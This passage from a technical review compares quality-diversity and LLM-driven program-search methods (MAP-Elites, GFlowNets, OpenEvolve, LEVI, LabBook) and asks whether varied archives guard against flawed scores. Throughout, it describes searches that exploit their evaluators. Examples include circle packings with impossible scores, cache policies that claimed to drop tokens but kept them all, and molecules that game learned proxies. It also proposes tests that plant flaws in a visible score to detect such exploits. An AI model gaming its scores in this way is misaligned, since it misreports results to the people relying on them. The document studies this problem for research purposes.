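In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 searches reached the limit of 20 trials.

### How much the archive contributed

Cully and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one or more of its parts, to find out which parts mattered. They used simulation because so many trials would have worn out the real robot. Each method had 480 runs, divided among six kinds of damage, each the loss of a different leg. The table gives the median speed of the best gait found.

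| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, trying gaits at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive and Gaussian process, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive with local search | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process without an archive | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Local search without an archive | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The fastest of 17 random elites reached about four-fifths of the speed achieved with the full method. Most of the speed therefore seems to come from the archive, though the updating added a useful improvement.

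But the methods without an archive also lacked the 40 million simulated evaluations. Isolating the benefit of variety would require testing the fastest gaits from the same simulation, whatever their type, on the damaged robot, and none of the versions did this. Those gaits might well have failed together, since many were probably variations on one gait that needed all six legs, but the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

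In a second experiment, the archive sometimes contained nothing suitable. A robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin after 14 different kinds of damage, using an archive sorted by the position of the gripper. Every run succeeded for 12 kinds of damage. For the other two, the success rates were 60% and 80%, because the poses that would have worked were so unusual that the archive didn't include them.

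### The simulator as a proxy

The simulator modeled an undamaged robot on flat ground, so its score was only a proxy for the damaged robot's speed. When the robot lost a leg, the simulator's scores were much too high for gaits that relied on that leg and less wrong for the others. This resembles the earlier case in which an archive helps most because candidates in the same cell share an error. After the robot lost its middle left leg, some of the gaits that had used that leg least still worked well.

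The exact descriptor mattered little, since results were similar when Cully and colleagues picked six descriptor features at random from a list of 63. All 63 described how the robot moved or used its legs, so most selections probably separated gaits that a given injury would affect differently. Code length, by contrast, is not connected in this way to the reasons a research result might fail.

The experiment is also easier than research in an important way, because the robot was damaged after the search had ended. MAP-Elites couldn't breed gaits that exploited the simulator's error about the missing leg, because the leg wasn't missing yet. A flaw in a research-value score usually exists from the start, so the search can find it and fill many cells with exploits. The robot results are strong evidence that an archive helps when circumstances change after selection, but much weaker evidence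 that it helps when the score is wrong during selection.

The later test was unusually good too. It took about eight seconds and measured almost exactly what the researchers wanted. But when the robot flipped over, its camera system sometimes wrongly recorded several meters of travel. The researchers set all distances below zero or above two meters to zero, since otherwise a gait that flipped the robot over might have won.

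### Sampling in proportion to the score

Drug discovery relies on a series of tests, each slower and more accurate than the last. In *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022) give typical numbers for an antibiotic. Software screens about a million candidates, of which about a thousand are tested on bacteria in the laboratory, about ten in small mammals, and perhaps one in humans. They argue that the early shortlists should be varied, because similar candidates tend to fail the later tests together.

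Suppose each of ten candidates has a 20% chance of passing the later tests. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 89%. If they are so similar that they all pass or all fail, it is only 20%. Ten independent candidates with a 2% chance each would do almost as well as the ten similar ones, so a varied list can be nearly as likely to produce a success even when its individual candidates are much weaker.

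Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, produce varied lists without sorting candidates into cells. Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, introduced them partly because early scores in drug discovery are only proxies for more expensive tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on one or a few high-scoring molecules. A GFlowNet instead aims to generate each molecule x with probability

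π(x) = R(x) / Σ R(x′), summed over all possible molecules x′

where R is the score, which must be positive. It builds a molecule piece by piece and learns a "flow" for each possible next piece. The flow out of a finished molecule equals its score, and the flow into each unfinished molecule equals the flow out of it.

For example, suppose a first piece A leads to molecules with scores of 6 and 2, while B leads to a single molecule with a score of 2. The flows through A and B are 8 and 2, so the network picks A 80% of the time. From A, it picks the best molecule 6/8 of the time, so that molecule's overall probability is 60%, equal to its share of the total score. Raising all scores to the fourth power would increase that probability to about 98%, so the exponent controls selection pressure.

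Bengio and colleagues tested the method with a learned model that predicted how well a molecule would bind to a particular protein, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. The model's data set of 300,000 molecules contained only 233 with scores above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 of them, only 39 of which were in the data set. The average similarity among its top 1,000 molecules was 0.44, compared with 0.62 for a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO and 0.59 for MARS, which searches by making small random edits. (The measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most similar.)

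Those results all use the learned score. A further experiment added a later test. In each round, each method proposed 200 molecules, and docking software estimated how well they fit the protein. The docking results were then used to retrain the learned score. The GFlowNet's best molecules consistently beat those from MARS and from random selection, and its candidates were more varied.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't compare a varied shortlist with a top-scoring one. The methods generated different pools of molecules, so the GFlowNet may have done better because it was better at finding high scores. PPO, the method that maximizes the score, was unstable in this experiment, and Bengio and colleagues didn't report its results. The docking software also wasn't an independent test, because the learned score was trained to predict its output. If the software overrates a certain kind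 of molecule, the learned score will too.

### When a list is too varied

Sampling in proportion to the score can also fill most of a shortlist with mediocre candidates, because there are so many of them. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sequences that can stop early or grow longer. Suppose a short protein sequence scores 1,000, and adding more amino acids always reduces the score to 1. With 20 amino acids to choose from, there are 8,000 ways to add three. A sampler choosing between the short sequence and these 8,000 would pick the short one 11% of the time. If the longer sequences added four amino acids instead of three, there would be 160,000 of them and the chance would fall to 0.6%.

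Their own method concentrates more strongly on high scores. In a search for variants of a 237-amino-acid fluorescent protein, the method's best setting produced distinct candidates with an average score of 2.95, compared with 1.90 for a GFlowNet. These scores came from the same learned proxy that guided the search, so they show that the method is better at finding varied candidates with high proxy scores, but not that the proteins would glow more brightly in a laboratory.

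Seeking variety can also take a search into regions where the proxy is unreliable. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) argues that earlier methods for making GFlowNets explore more widely assumed an accurate proxy, which is unrealistic when the proxy is trained on little data. It proposes a more conservative search, with a setting that balances novelty against robustness outside the training data. An archive that rewards every newly filled cell does not limit the search in this way.

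### Choosing candidates whose errors differ

A shortlist needs candidates whose scores are wrong for different reasons, which isn't quite the same as candidates that look different. Laboratories face this problem when they test molecules in batches. The simplest rule is to take the k highest scorers, which *Computer-Aided Multi-Objective Optimization in Small Molecule Discovery* (2022) calls top-k batching. Many alternatives add a measure of structural difference, but some newer ones instead use the correlation between errors in the candidates' scores.

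*Batched Bayesian optimization by maximizing the probability of including the optimum* (2024) chooses the batch most likely to contain the best candidate. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) also considers the expected value of the best candidate in the batch. Both rules penalize candidates whose predictions are likely to be wrong together.

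Suppose a laboratory can test two of three molecules. A and its close relative A′ both have predicted values of 10, and B has a predicted value of 9.5. Each prediction's error has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors for A and A′ are identical, testing both gives an expected best value of 10, the same as testing one. If B's error is independent, testing A and B gives about 10.9. If the errors for A and A′ instead have a correlation of 0.9, B is still the better second choice as long as its predicted value is above about 7.8.

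This explains why a varied list can be worth a lower average score, and roughly how much lower. The method needs a model that can estimate which errors are correlated, and research groups rarely have such a model for their ideas. The 2024 study claims only that its rule finds top molecules as efficiently as the best existing alternatives, so the practical gain over them may be small.

### Molecule generators that exploit the score

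A varied shortlist doesn't help if every candidate on it scores well only by exploiting flaws in the score. The risk of this depends partly on when the system uses the score. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, distinguish generators that imitate existing molecules from goal-directed ones, which search for molecules with chosen properties. The review *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* describes a score's flaws as serious but relatively contained when the score only ranks finished molecules. When the score also guides generation, the model may learn to exploit those flaws and produce molecules that score well but are no better as drugs. MAP-Elites carries this greater risk because it uses the score to decide which candidates can have offspring.

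Another review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, lists reward hacking and loss of variety as separate problems of goal-directed generation. Fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design* recommends varied sets because errors in learned scores carry over to the generators. That is a good reason to hedge, but a varied set can still contain many molecules that exploit the score in different ways.

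One way to detect exploits is to train a second scoring model on separate measurements and see whether the generated molecules still score well. This can reveal mistakes that come from one model's data, but not mistakes in the measurements themselves if both data sets came from the same faulty procedure.

### Conditions for a useful shortlist

A varied shortlist helps if the score's errors differ between cells, so that one cell's elite can be sound while another's is overrated. To tell them apart, the later test must be independent of the score. If a language model scores proposals and a similar model judges the finished reports, both may reward confident writing.

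If the later test is imperfect, variety can be harmful, because it gives exploits as well as good candidates more chances to pass. Suppose a shortlist contains nine exploits and one sound candidate, and each kind of exploit independently has a 20% chance of passing the later test. If all nine exploits use the same trick, there is an 80% chance that they all fail. If they use nine different tricks, that chance is only 13%.

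The budget also has to cover enough elites. If one elite in ten is sound, testing five at random finds a sound one 41% of the time, and testing twenty finds one 88% of the time. The robot needed only about eight trials to search 13,000 gaits because it used each result to update its predictions for similar gaits. A research group could likewise test a few very different elites first, then postpone testing those that closely resemble any that fail. This works only if similar ideas tend to fail for the same reason, and it is slow when each test takes weeks.

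Finally, the later test has to influence the choice of winner. Systems such as DeepEvolve return the candidate with the highest search score, so they lose this benefit of the archive. If the later test is noisy, it's better to combine both results, with more weight on the more accurate one, than to ignore the original score.

### What could serve as the later test in research?

In some areas of mathematics, a computer can check a result exactly. In *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026) searched for arrangements of equal squares that are hard to hit with a few horizontal and vertical lines. The score is the smallest number of whole lines that hits every square, divided by the smallest total when fractions of lines are allowed. In the best earlier example, four squares needed three whole lines but a fractional total of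 two, for a ratio of 1.5.

Calculating this ratio means solving a hard optimization problem, so the search ranked candidates by a score that was quicker to compute, and an exact solver checked the best ones at regular intervals. The automated search reached 20/13, or about 1.54, and then stopped improving however long it ran. With a structured starting point from an expert, it reached 14/9, or about 1.56. Ajwani and colleagues conclude that the diversity of the starting set matters, but the expert also reformulated the problem, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The exact check is still a nearly ideal later test, because an arrangement that merely exploits the quicker score can't pass it.

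For most machine-learning research, the nearest equivalent is a held-out task, meaning data or problems that the search has never used. Testing on one usually takes one more run per candidate, which may last minutes for a small program or days for a large model. In the Kaggle experiment described earlier, choosing final submissions by hidden test scores won more medals. But a held-out task is no longer fully independent once a group has used it to pick the winner. If the group picks the best of 100 elites this way, the winner's held-out score will be somewhat inflated, and the group needs a third set of data to report a fair result.

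Replication can mean two different tests. Rerunning the same code takes as long as the original experiment and exposes lucky results but not exploits. Having someone rebuild the method from a written description catches many exploits too. The cache policies that were supposed to drop tokens but kept them all, for example, would probably have failed if someone had reimplemented their stated rule. But rebuilding takes far longer. At the average of 103 hours per idea in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, ten elites would take about 1,000 hours and a hundred about five working years.

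Expert reading is faster, probably taking hours per candidate, but ratings of proposals in the same study correlated only weakly with ratings of the finished work. Reading proposals is therefore closer to another quick score than to a better test. Reading finished papers is more informative, but someone has to do the research first.

A group could combine these tests much as drug developers do, running held-out tasks on many elites and then independently replicating the few that remain. It would have to preserve some variety at each stage. If the group keeps only the ten of 100 elites that score highest on the held-out task, and all ten use the same method, the replications will mostly test one idea ten times.

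## What do these methods cost in efficiency?

A search that maintains variety uses part of its budget on candidates other than the current best. This helps if the current best leads to a dead end, and otherwise slows the search down. Theory gives some idea of how large the slowdown can get, and several recent trials have measured it by giving different search methods the same budget.

### More descriptors, many more cells

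When each descriptor is divided into ten ranges, adding a descriptor multiplies the number of grid cells by ten, so six descriptors give a million cells. The table's costs for such grids are based on the 25 to 40 programs per dollar that Gideoni and colleagues got from the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on mathematical problems.

| Descriptors | Cells | Cost of one program per cell | Programs needed to fill every cell at random |
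|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | $2.50 to $4 | 519 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $25 to $40 | 7,485 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $250 to $400 | 97,876 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | $25,000 to $40,000 | 14.4 million |

The last column assumes that each new program is equally likely to land in any cell. Filling all M cells then takes an average of M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) programs, because late in the search most programs land in cells that are already full. A real search needs more programs, since some cells are much harder to reach than others.

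Cells in the grid can stay empty without using compute. The bigger problem with a very fine grid, as with DeepEvolve's, is that programs rarely compete, so MAP-Elites draws its parents evenly from almost everything it has tried.

Choosing parents uniformly from an archive can require many more children than always developing the best program. Suppose a good result takes ten successive improvements to one program, and one child in ten improves on its parent. A greedy loop, which always develops the best program, needs about 100 children. MAP-Elites with 25 filled cells picks the right parent once in 25 draws on average, so it needs about 2,500 children in the worst case, where the other 24 elites contribute nothing. But if the best program is a dead end, the greedy loop may never reach the good result.

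One way to avoid the growth in cells is to fix their number. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a program search that uses the CVT method described earlier. In its systems experiments, the archive has 50 cells however many descriptors it uses, so the cells have to be broad. With six descriptors, 50 cells are about as coarse as a grid with two ranges per descriptor, which would have 64 cells. Quite different programs may therefore have to compete for the same cell.

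### Uniform coverage of behavior space

Novelty search has no grid, but it has a similar problem with large descriptor spaces. *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) discusses the idea that novelty search tends toward uniform sampling of behavior space in the long run. The reward for reaching a region falls as more candidates land there, so the search selects fewer parents from crowded regions and more from sparse ones until it has covered all regions about equally.

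Novelty search works much better than generating random controllers. Most random controllers in a maze probably drive into the nearest wall, so their final positions cluster around the start. Spreading final positions evenly over the maze requires robots that can get around walls, which is why novelty search can solve mazes that random search can't.

Uniform coverage also means that the search doesn't concentrate on good regions. If good results take up 1% of the behavior space, about 1% of the candidates eventually fall there. If a good result must fall in the right tenth of the range for each of six descriptors, only one candidate in a million does. In an unbounded space, the search may never approach uniform coverage, which is consistent with the poor results in the maze without outer walls.

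### When MAP-Elites is provably faster

Diversity can also save time. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that keeps only the highest scorers, on two families of hard problems: choosing a limited number of items whose benefits overlap, and covering a set of requirements at the lowest cost. MAP-Elites reaches a guaranteed solution quality in time that grows moderately with problem size, while the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time on some instances.

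For example, suppose an engineer can install up to 10 of 100 possible sensors and wants them to cover as much of a building as possible. MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of sensors, from 0 to 10, and starts with none installed.

1. The ten best sensors would together close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage. At least one of them must therefore close a tenth of that gap alone.
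2. MAP-Elites picks the elite with the most progress so far with probability 1/11. If mutation switches each sensor on or off with probability 1/100, it adds only the right sensor about 0.37% of the time.
3. Each step therefore takes at most about 3,000 evaluations on average, and ten steps take at most about 30,000.
4. After ten steps, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the gap remains, so the coverage is at least 65% of the best possible.

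A quality-diversity algorithm never loses progress, because a selection of four sensors competes only with other selections of four. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm soon fills its population with selections of ten, since more sensors cover more area. It can then get stuck where every improvement requires several swaps at once. Swapping five particular sensors for five others takes ten specific changes, and mutation makes all ten at once less than once in 10²⁰ attempts.

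The proofs show that keeping low-scoring partial solutions can make an impractical search practical. However, they compare MAP-Elites with another general-purpose method. An engineer who tried every remaining sensor at each step and added the best one would get the same 65% guarantee after 955 evaluations. The speed-up also depends on a descriptor that separates the necessary intermediate steps, and nobody knows in advance which descriptor would do that for a research problem.

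### Adding OpenEvolve's parts one at a time

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* is the largest trial on equal budgets. A harness is the code around a language model that controls which earlier programs are given to the model and what happens to the new program. The study compared 30 harnesses using more than 3.1 million model calls. This scale is important because the results of program searches vary a lot from run to run, and most earlier comparisons used only a few runs.

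The test ran four models, ranging from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, on each of three problems, for 12 combinations in all. The problems were packing circles into a square, placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem), and finding a function that does well on a measure called the second autocorrelation inequality. Each run had 1,600 model calls for the two small Qwen models, 320 for GPT-OSS-20B and 160 for GPT-OSS-120B.

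The baseline was a greedy loop that always develops the best program so far. The researchers then added OpenEvolve's parts in stages:

- choosing the parent from the K highest scorers instead of only the best
- sometimes choosing it from every program tried so far
- making fewer children per parent, which leaves time for more rounds
- adding other programs to the prompt as inspirations, selected from a MAP-Elites grid
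- running several islands.

They ran each harness five times on every combination and compared its best score with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random from a pool of 30 or 100. The majority-win score is the share of 100,000 such draws in which the harness beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations. A harness exactly as good as the baseline should average about 0.39, the chance of getting seven or more heads in 12 coin flips.

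| Harness | Majority-win score |
|---|---|
| Greedy, with 20% of parents chosen from everything tried | 0.914 |
| Equivalent to the baseline, on average | 0.39 |
| Full OpenEvolve | 0.033 |

With 30 harnesses, both extremes could easily be due to chance. A harness no better than the baseline would score 0.914 or higher only 2.3% of the time, but this figure rises to 68% after correcting for the 30 tests. About 2% of harnesses equivalent to the baseline would score lower than full OpenEvolve, which also wouldn't be significant after the same correction.

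The average scores are stronger evidence against OpenEvolve, at least with small models. On circle packing and the autocorrelation problem, its one-island version averaged lower with both Qwen models than almost every sample of baseline runs.

### How much of this is due to the archive?

The study doesn't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites, because it adds the grid and the inspirations at the same stage. But its detailed results allow a comparison of runs just before and just after that stage, with the same settings for choosing parents. Each figure below is the average of five runs, and higher is better.

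| Problem | Qwen2.5-3B, before and after | Qwen3-4B, before and after | GPT-OSS-20B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.667, 0.442 | 0.824, 0.703 | 0.961, 0.944 |
| Heilbronn triangle | 0.209, 0.004 | 0.233, 0.589 | 0.918, 0.652 |
| Autocorrelation inequality | 0.930, 0.914 | 0.945, 0.912 | 0.945, 0.926 |

The average fell in eight of nine cases. The most likely cause may be the longer prompt, since several extra programs could easily confuse a model with 3 billion parameters. These runs also used the grid to choose only the inspirations, not the parent, so they didn't test the original MAP-Elites rule for choosing parents. The trial is still good evidence against using OpenEvolve with small models.

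Its closest approximation to that rule was a harness that always chose the parent at random from everything tried so far. This lowered the average score on at least 10 of the 12 combinations. With Qwen3-4B on the Heilbronn problem, for example, the average fell from 0.321 to 0.111. Ignoring the score entirely when choosing parents evidently hurts performance substantially, though a real archive would at least have removed the worst program of each kind.

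Ignoring the score 20% of the time did little harm and sometimes helped. On the Heilbronn problem, the average rose with all four models, including from 0.830 to 0.922 with GPT-OSS-20B. This approach also preserves variety without a descriptor, and requires only that the search store every program.

Choosing parents from a larger set of top scorers had little effect, and the study reports no significant gain from this change alone. One apparent exception is the Heilbronn problem with GPT-OSS-120B, where the best of five runs that kept ten top scorers reached 0.954, just above the best of 30 baseline runs at 0.950. The published p-value is below 0.00001, but that greatly overstates the evidence. If the two methods were identical, the best of all 35 runs would be one of the five new ones about 14% of the time. The researchers describe the results for single combinations as exploratory.

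Large lists of top scorers probably don't help because their entries are similar. The ten best programs in a run are often versions of the same program, so sampling from them somewhat weakens selection for high scores without adding much variety.

### Running several searches and stopping the weak ones

If nobody knows which harness will suit a problem, one option is to start several and drop those that fall behind. The same study tested this using its stored runs, giving every strategy a budget equal to five complete runs.

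| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen harness, run five times | 82.49% |
| Greedy baseline, run five times | 84.35% |
| Five different harnesses, run once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve started, then cut to five, two and one | 85.75% |

The last strategy makes its cuts after 25%, 50% and 75% of a run. Its four stages use the equivalent of 5 full runs ((12 + 5 + 2 + 1) × 0.25 = 5). It works because early scores help predict final ones. Halfway through, the rank correlation between the current and final scores was above 0.7 in 11 of the 12 combinations. After a tenth of the run, the correlation was between 0 and 0.47.

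Almost two-thirds of the gain of 1.4 percentage points comes from the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem, where the score rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. With Qwen3-4B on the same problem, the score fell from 56.1% to 52.4%. Pruning also relies on the assumption that a slow start predicts a poor finish, which is false when the objective is deceptive. It would never remove a search that reached an exploit early.

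### Simple sampling as a rival

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether a search needs any of this machinery by using two simple baselines. Independent sampling asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of 20 programs, then shows the model three chosen at random from those that ran successfully and asks for new ones. It starts again after ten batches. Both methods use the score only to choose the final winner, not to choose what the model sees next.

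They compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems about mathematical bounds and on ten practical optimization problems from ALE-Bench, which tests how well systems write heuristics. On ten Kaggle competitions, they used AIDE, which was designed for such tasks.

| Comparison | Budget per problem | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds, against ShinkaEvolve | $20 | 2 wins, 2 ties, 5 losses | 4 wins, 2 ties, 3 losses |
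| Heuristics, against ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs | 8 wins, 2 losses | 8 wins, 2 losses |
| Kaggle competitions, against AIDE | 24 hours | 2 wins, 8 losses | 6 wins, 4 losses |

Gideoni and colleagues conclude that simple baselines match or beat the complex systems in every area. That is fair for sequential sampling, but independent sampling lost more often than it won on the mathematical and Kaggle problems, so building on earlier programs seems to help. The evidence on mathematical bounds is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The Kaggle comparison doesn't directly test archives, since AIDE wasn't designed as a quality-diversity method.

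Simple sampling was also faster because its programs can run in parallel. A mathematical problem took one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

Sequential sampling uses little selection, which is its most interesting feature for the problem of bad scores. A program that exploits the evaluator is no more likely to appear in the next prompt than any other working program. It can still be chosen as the final result, but its high score doesn't help it spread during the search. If this doesn't hurt performance, sequential sampling may reduce selection pressure with less overhead than maintaining a grid. Gideoni and colleagues didn't test that possibility.

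They also found that how a person sets up the problem can matter more than the search method. On one bound, where lower is better, the two baselines and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3521. When they reformulated the problem to search a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

### ShinkaEvolve's sample efficiency

ShinkaEvolve has performed well on circle packing. Its published run used 150 programs and cost about $12, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples for its results. In the $20 comparison, the radii of its 26 packed circles summed to 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 and sequential sampling's 2.63590.

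Part of this efficiency comes from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing circles in the corners and using a particular software package to optimize the radii. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. The simple baselines did slightly worse with the hints, so the prompt may be tailored to ShinkaEvolve's own mistakes. Three runs each are too few to say exactly how much of the efficiency comes from the hints.

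ShinkaEvolve combines an archive, a rule for choosing between several language models, and filters that reject programs too similar to earlier ones. None of the comparisons removes only the archive, so we can't tell from ShinkaEvolve's results how much the archive contributes.

### What LEVI gains from a redesigned archive

LEVI is the best recent evidence that building a better archive can save at least as much as it costs. Tanveer argues that many systems compensate for poor archives by using expensive language models. LEVI instead starts by generating a series of programs that differ from each other, and keeps even the bad ones. It uses these programs to set the scale of its descriptors, which can include the code's structure, such as the number of loops, and its behavior, such as scores on individual test cases.

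A small model then makes about 90% of the changes. Occasionally, LEVI gives a larger model high-scoring programs from widely separated groups of cells and prompts it to write one that belongs to none of those groups. DeepEvolve does nearly the opposite, choosing most inspirations from nearby cells.

LEVI had the best score on six of seven problems in computer systems research. Its runs cost $4.50 on most problems, compared with $15 to $30 for the published runs of five other systems. Those systems used different and more expensive models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search method from the price of the model.

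A second comparison removed that difference by giving LEVI, OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA (originally designed to improve prompts) the same small model and 750 evaluations. Each system ran three times on two problems. On scheduling database transactions, LEVI finished with a score of 67.6, OpenEvolve with 59.9 and GEPA with 54.4. On scheduling computing jobs on cheap machines that may shut down without warning, LEVI nearly reached its best score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve took more than 600 to approach the same level.

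Tanveer also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. The table gives average final scores from three runs.

| Version | Transaction scheduling | Job scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive design | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Weaker descriptors | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No varied seeds | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Starting from varied programs made the largest difference. Descriptors mattered only for job scheduling, where several kinds of algorithm were competitive. For transactions, one kind dominated, so better descriptors had little to preserve. This suggests when an archive is useful, but neither change removed the archive, so the varied starting programs might have helped a plain list of programs just as much.

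On a problem about balancing work between graphics chips, the full LEVI system scored 63.9. Without its larger model, it stopped at 57.2, and its elites all had the same structure. As in DeepEvolve's runs without web research, the archive couldn't make up for ideas the model never generated.

LEVI saves money by making more attempts with cheaper models. Tanveer acknowledges that this is a bad trade when each evaluation takes hours, as it does when the candidate is a method for training a large model.

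### Which experiments isolate the archive?

The CodeEvolve experiment described earlier comes closest to isolating the effect of variety, because it compared MAP-Elites with a plain list of top scorers. MAP-Elites got better results. The Darwin Gödel Machine's version without an archive lacked both memory and variety, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* and CodeEvolve used their archives differently and with different models, so their results may not conflict, even though they seem to. Together they suggest that cells can help a search that uses them well, but adding a grid to an existing system may only make its prompts longer. An easy test would be to run one system with its grid, with a plain list of the same length, and with a random sample of earlier programs, all with the same prompts and budget.

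### A notebook instead of a population

An archive limits what the search remembers, and the saving may not justify the lost information. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps every program and result in a log. A single language-model agent also maintains a short notebook of which approaches it has tried, what it has learned and what still looks promising.

In each round, the agent receives the notebook, the latest program with its result, and how long ago the best score appeared. It can then make as many as five requests for a list of past scores, the code of a particular program or the full feedback on it. It then writes a new program and rewrites the notebook. The method has no cells, islands or rules for choosing parents.

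Yuan and colleagues compared this method with OpenEvolve and two newer evolutionary systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, on 49 open-ended computer science problems. They ran each system three times with each of two inexpensive models and measured cost in dollars rather than rounds, since one round can involve several model calls.

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| LabBook's lead over the best rival (100-point scale) | 6.1 | 6.9 |
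| AdaEvolve's cost per problem to reach its final score | $0.348 | $0.821 |
| LabBook's cost per problem to pass that score | $0.243 | $0.420 |

LabBook had the best or equal-best score on all nine further tasks with DeepSeek and on seven of them with Qwen. It wasn't always cheaper. With Qwen, it spent $0.82 on circle packing and scored 0.935, while AdaEvolve spent $0.40 and scored 0.951. The rival systems ran with default settings, which may not have suited these models or problems.

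These results weaken the case for using archives as memory, because an unfinished idea doesn't need its own cell if the agent can look it up in the log.

However, all the information passes through one notebook, and the agent chooses what to record there. If the agent mistakes an exploit for a discovery, it may record the exploit as the most promising approach and use it in every later program. A population would at least contain some programs that didn't descend from the exploit. Yuan and colleagues' system returns the highest-scoring program at the end, as most of the other systems do.

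### The price of testing elites again

Using an archive well includes paying to rerun its elites. For the scaffold searches described earlier, Gideoni and colleagues estimate that evaluating one scaffold usually costs $1 to $10, and that a typical search evaluates about 50 for $300, or $6 each.

The example below is this reference's own calculation. A search evaluates 50 scaffolds with three runs per question. Testing a scaffold with ten more runs per question costs $20. The measurement error after three runs has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, as estimated earlier. Suppose the scaffolds' true accuracies have the same standard deviation, the errors and true accuracies are both normally distributed, and the archive has ten cells of five scaffolds each. The last column shows how far the winner's true accuracy should exceed the average scaffold's.

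| Plan | Total cost | Winner's expected advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scaffolds, no retest | $300 | 3.5 points |
| 83 scaffolds, no retest | $500 | 3.8 points |
| 50 scaffolds, ten elites retested | $500 | 4.3 points |
| 50 scaffolds, all retested | $1,300 | 4.5 points |

Retesting the elites adds $200 to the cost, an increase of two-thirds, and gains 0.8 points. Spending that $200 on 33 more scaffolds would gain only 0.3 points. Retesting everything costs another $800 and adds about 0.2 points. The winner under the third plan is the elite with the best average over all 13 runs, including the original ones.

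Retesting the ten top scorers regardless of cell would do about as well with the same amount of testing, as in case A, where the errors were also independent.

The case for repeating an evaluation is different in other kinds of research. Remeasuring the total radius of a given circle packing gives the same result, so it adds nothing. With a language-model judge, a second rating may cost only a few cents, but it repeats the judge's biases. A better test, such as having people carry out the ideas, can cost far more than the whole search.

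LEVI reduces the testing needed to search for better prompts, but it may discard good ones early. It scores most candidates on only 30 or 40 examples, chosen because they rank five early prompts in nearly the same order as the full set does. It uses the full set only to choose among late candidates. On average, it used 2,191 test runs per task, compared with 4,985 for GEPA, and achieved a similar overall score. But later prompts may be quite different from the five used to choose the examples, so the smaller set may rank them wrongly. The full test at the end can correct a wrong choice among the remaining prompts, but it can't recover a good prompt that the shorter test eliminated.

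### These trials can't measure protection

Almost all of these trials evaluate a search by the same score that guided it. They can therefore estimate how much diversity reduces efficiency, but they can't show whether it protects against a bad score. That protection was unnecessary in most of the mathematical problems, because a valid packing with a larger total radius really is better.

Where the evaluator has flaws, the comparison can favor the wrong method, because counting exploits as successes makes a search that avoids them look inefficient. In the Vesper experiment, uninspected searches produced circle packings with impossible scores above 10 billion. If nobody had noticed, those searches would have outscored every search that didn't exploit the evaluator, and inspection would have looked like a waste of money.

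The Kaggle competitions and the prompt searches are partial exceptions because both used separate data for the final results, which can reveal a winner that was merely lucky on the validation data. But they still use the same kind of measure, and none of them compares the same system with and without its archive.

To test protection against programs that exploit the score, researchers could run both versions on the same budget and record two scores for every program, one that guides the search and a stricter one that stays hidden until the end. Kaggle competitions are a practical place to start because they already have hidden test data and the runs cost little compared with employing experts. Researchers could also plant a known flaw in the visible score and count how many of the final programs exploit it.
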